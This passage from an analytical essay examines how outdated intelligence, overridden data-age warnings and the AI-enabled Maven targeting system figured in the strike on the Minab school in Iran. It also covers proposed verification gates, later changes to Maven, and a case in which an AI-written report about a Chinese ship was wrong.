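The Pentagon's findings might settle this. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. A US official told CNN that the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was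 still unpublished on 23 October.

As of early July, the military had also not ordered the DIA's usual detailed review of a notable strike. CNN's sources called this unprecedented. The US official said the independent inquiry replaced the DIA review.

### What part AI played

During the war, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude and, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

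Whether AI contributed to this strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Prospect, a British magazine, states that the military used the AI tools to identify targets including the school. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion, not reporting a finding, when he said a human made the final call.

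These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People failed to update the entry and later approved the strike, but in between, Maven could have read the entry and put the building on a list of recommended targets. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, which identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. If that account is accurate, AI didn't create the error but may have helped it pass through quickly.

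Claude's role is even less clear. Maven has many parts, so a recommendation from Maven doesn't show what the language model inside it did. Claude may have ranked the site, summarised the entry or played no part in the recommendation.

By officials' accounts, the false label was in a database that people and programs consulted before the strike, so it was runtime corruption. Retraining a model on newer data would not have corrected the entry. Just Security warns that machine-learning systems trained on historical data can repeat historical errors at scale, which is a real but separate risk.

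### An authentic record that was too old

A check on the record's origin would have found nothing wrong. It came from the DIA, the agency responsible for such data, and there are no reports of tampering. A digital signature on the record would have been valid, and integrity labels would have marked it as trusted.

A check on the record's age should have caught the problem, and CNN reported that the software did warn about old data. This warning was something like an expiry rule, but commanders could ignore it.

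Another weakness of such warnings is that they appear on every old entry, whether or not the site has changed. The Decoder notes that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If much of the Iranian list was similarly old, the warnings would not have singled out the school, and commanders may have come to see them as routine.

The reported reviews of the building may also have made the entry look more recent than it was, if the database recorded the date of the last review rather than the date someone last observed the site.

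### Contrary evidence that nobody connected

Several other sources could have exposed the error. The 2019 note was inside the intelligence system, the school had been present online for years, and public mapping data showed it. On 4 March, four days after the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial images, without needing secret intelligence, to suggest that outdated targeting information might be the cause. The reporters did have the advantage of knowing where to look, which an analyst with thousands of targets lacks.

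The military's other safeguards were less independent than they might appear. CENTCOM officers worked from the DIA's label. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same DIA data would not have revealed the error. If the database entry, the coordinates and the lawyer's approval all depended on that label, together they were little better as evidence than the label alone. Maven's recommendation would also have added nothing if Maven took the site's classification from the same database.

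A recent satellite photograph would have been a much better check, because what it shows doesn't depend on whether a clerk updated the database.

The analyst's note shows that a second source is not enough to prevent an error. Someone had found the right answer seven years earlier, but at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. An agent that could search only the target database would have failed as the officers did, however much it doubted the entry.

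### A record that looked normal and a building that did not

The entry would probably have passed a plausibility check on its text. An IRGC naval base stood on the same block, so "IRGC facility" was a reasonable description of the location. The entry's reported details are also consistent with each other.

The building did not look like a military site. Workers had removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Amnesty International (2026) found people visible in front of the walled-off school in a satellite image from 1 December 2025, less than three months before the strike. The paint on the grounds and walls also appeared newer than in September 2024.

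Each sign is weak alone, since soldiers also play sports and a base can have a fence inside it, but together they are much stronger evidence. A model that compares images with database labels could plausibly have flagged the site for human review. It would have needed a recent image and an instruction to look, because the text gave little reason for suspicion.

The laws of war require planners to do everything feasible to verify a target. If they are unsure whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. That presumption helps only if someone knows there is a school, and the database entry did not show one.

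### Whether a doubting model would have helped

If CNN's sources are right, software had already flagged doubts and commanders had overridden them, so one more general warning about old data from a model would probably have changed nothing.

A more specific warning might have worked better, such as "This building has a playground and its own street entrance, and a public map shows a school here." An officer can confirm that in minutes, whereas "This intelligence is out of date" applies to many targets and takes hours to check. The specific warning would also be harder to dismiss for the sake of speed, because an officer who ignored it would know what might be at stake. This is a judgement about how people would react, and no one has tested it in this case.

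The surer remedy is for the software to withhold a target until someone has compared it with a recent image and signed the result. In the experiments on false accusations, gates on irreversible actions prevented damage even when the agent reached the wrong conclusion. Here the gate would have to constrain people as well as software, and senior officers can usually order a way around one. Requiring a signature for any override would at least record who made that choice.

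The argument for bypassing the warnings is that checking everything takes too long in a war. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare one target with a recent image, checking 3,000 would take 1,500 hours, or about two working days for 100 analysts. That is a real delay, and there may not have been 100 analysts available. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017.

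But the analysts do not need to check every target equally closely. If an automated comparison with public maps flagged 5% of the list, the detailed checks would take 75 hours, or about one working day for ten people. Without any check, if only 1 in 1,000 entries described a site that had since become civilian, a list of 3,000 would contain three such sites.

The earlier rule for when to check clearly favours checking here. The school was a fixed building, so it would still have been there a day later, and CENTCOM could have struck the base while leaving the doubtful building off the list. Some military targets move and can escape during a delay, which is a reason to treat urgent targets separately. It doesn't justify skipping the check for a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

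### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information about civilian activity around targets. It has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

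These changes address the right gaps. Public information gives analysts a source that doesn't depend on the DIA's labels, and comparing old entries with current images could reveal a school that the entries don't show. The military hasn't published figures on how many civilian sites the new checks catch or how many valid targets they wrongly flag, so outsiders can't judge how well the checks work.

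Maven cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a building and an analyst removes that building from one strike list, the next person to read the database will still find the false entry. The 2019 note failed for much the same reason, because its correct observation never reached the official record.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. Secrecy around the inquiry may also slow improvement. One of CNN's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the investigation, and only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used that information.

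### An AI-written report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported on a case in which the AI produced the false information itself. An AI-written intelligence report about a Chinese ship was wrong, but people treated it as fact, and it nearly led to a boarding. The Minab record had been true when someone wrote it, so its age was the main clue that it might be wrong. A newly generated report has no such clue, and its recent date makes it look more reliable. The most useful check on such a report is to find out where it came from. The report should say that a model wrote it and link each claim to the observations behind it, so that an officer can look for the original evidence before sending anyone to board a ship.
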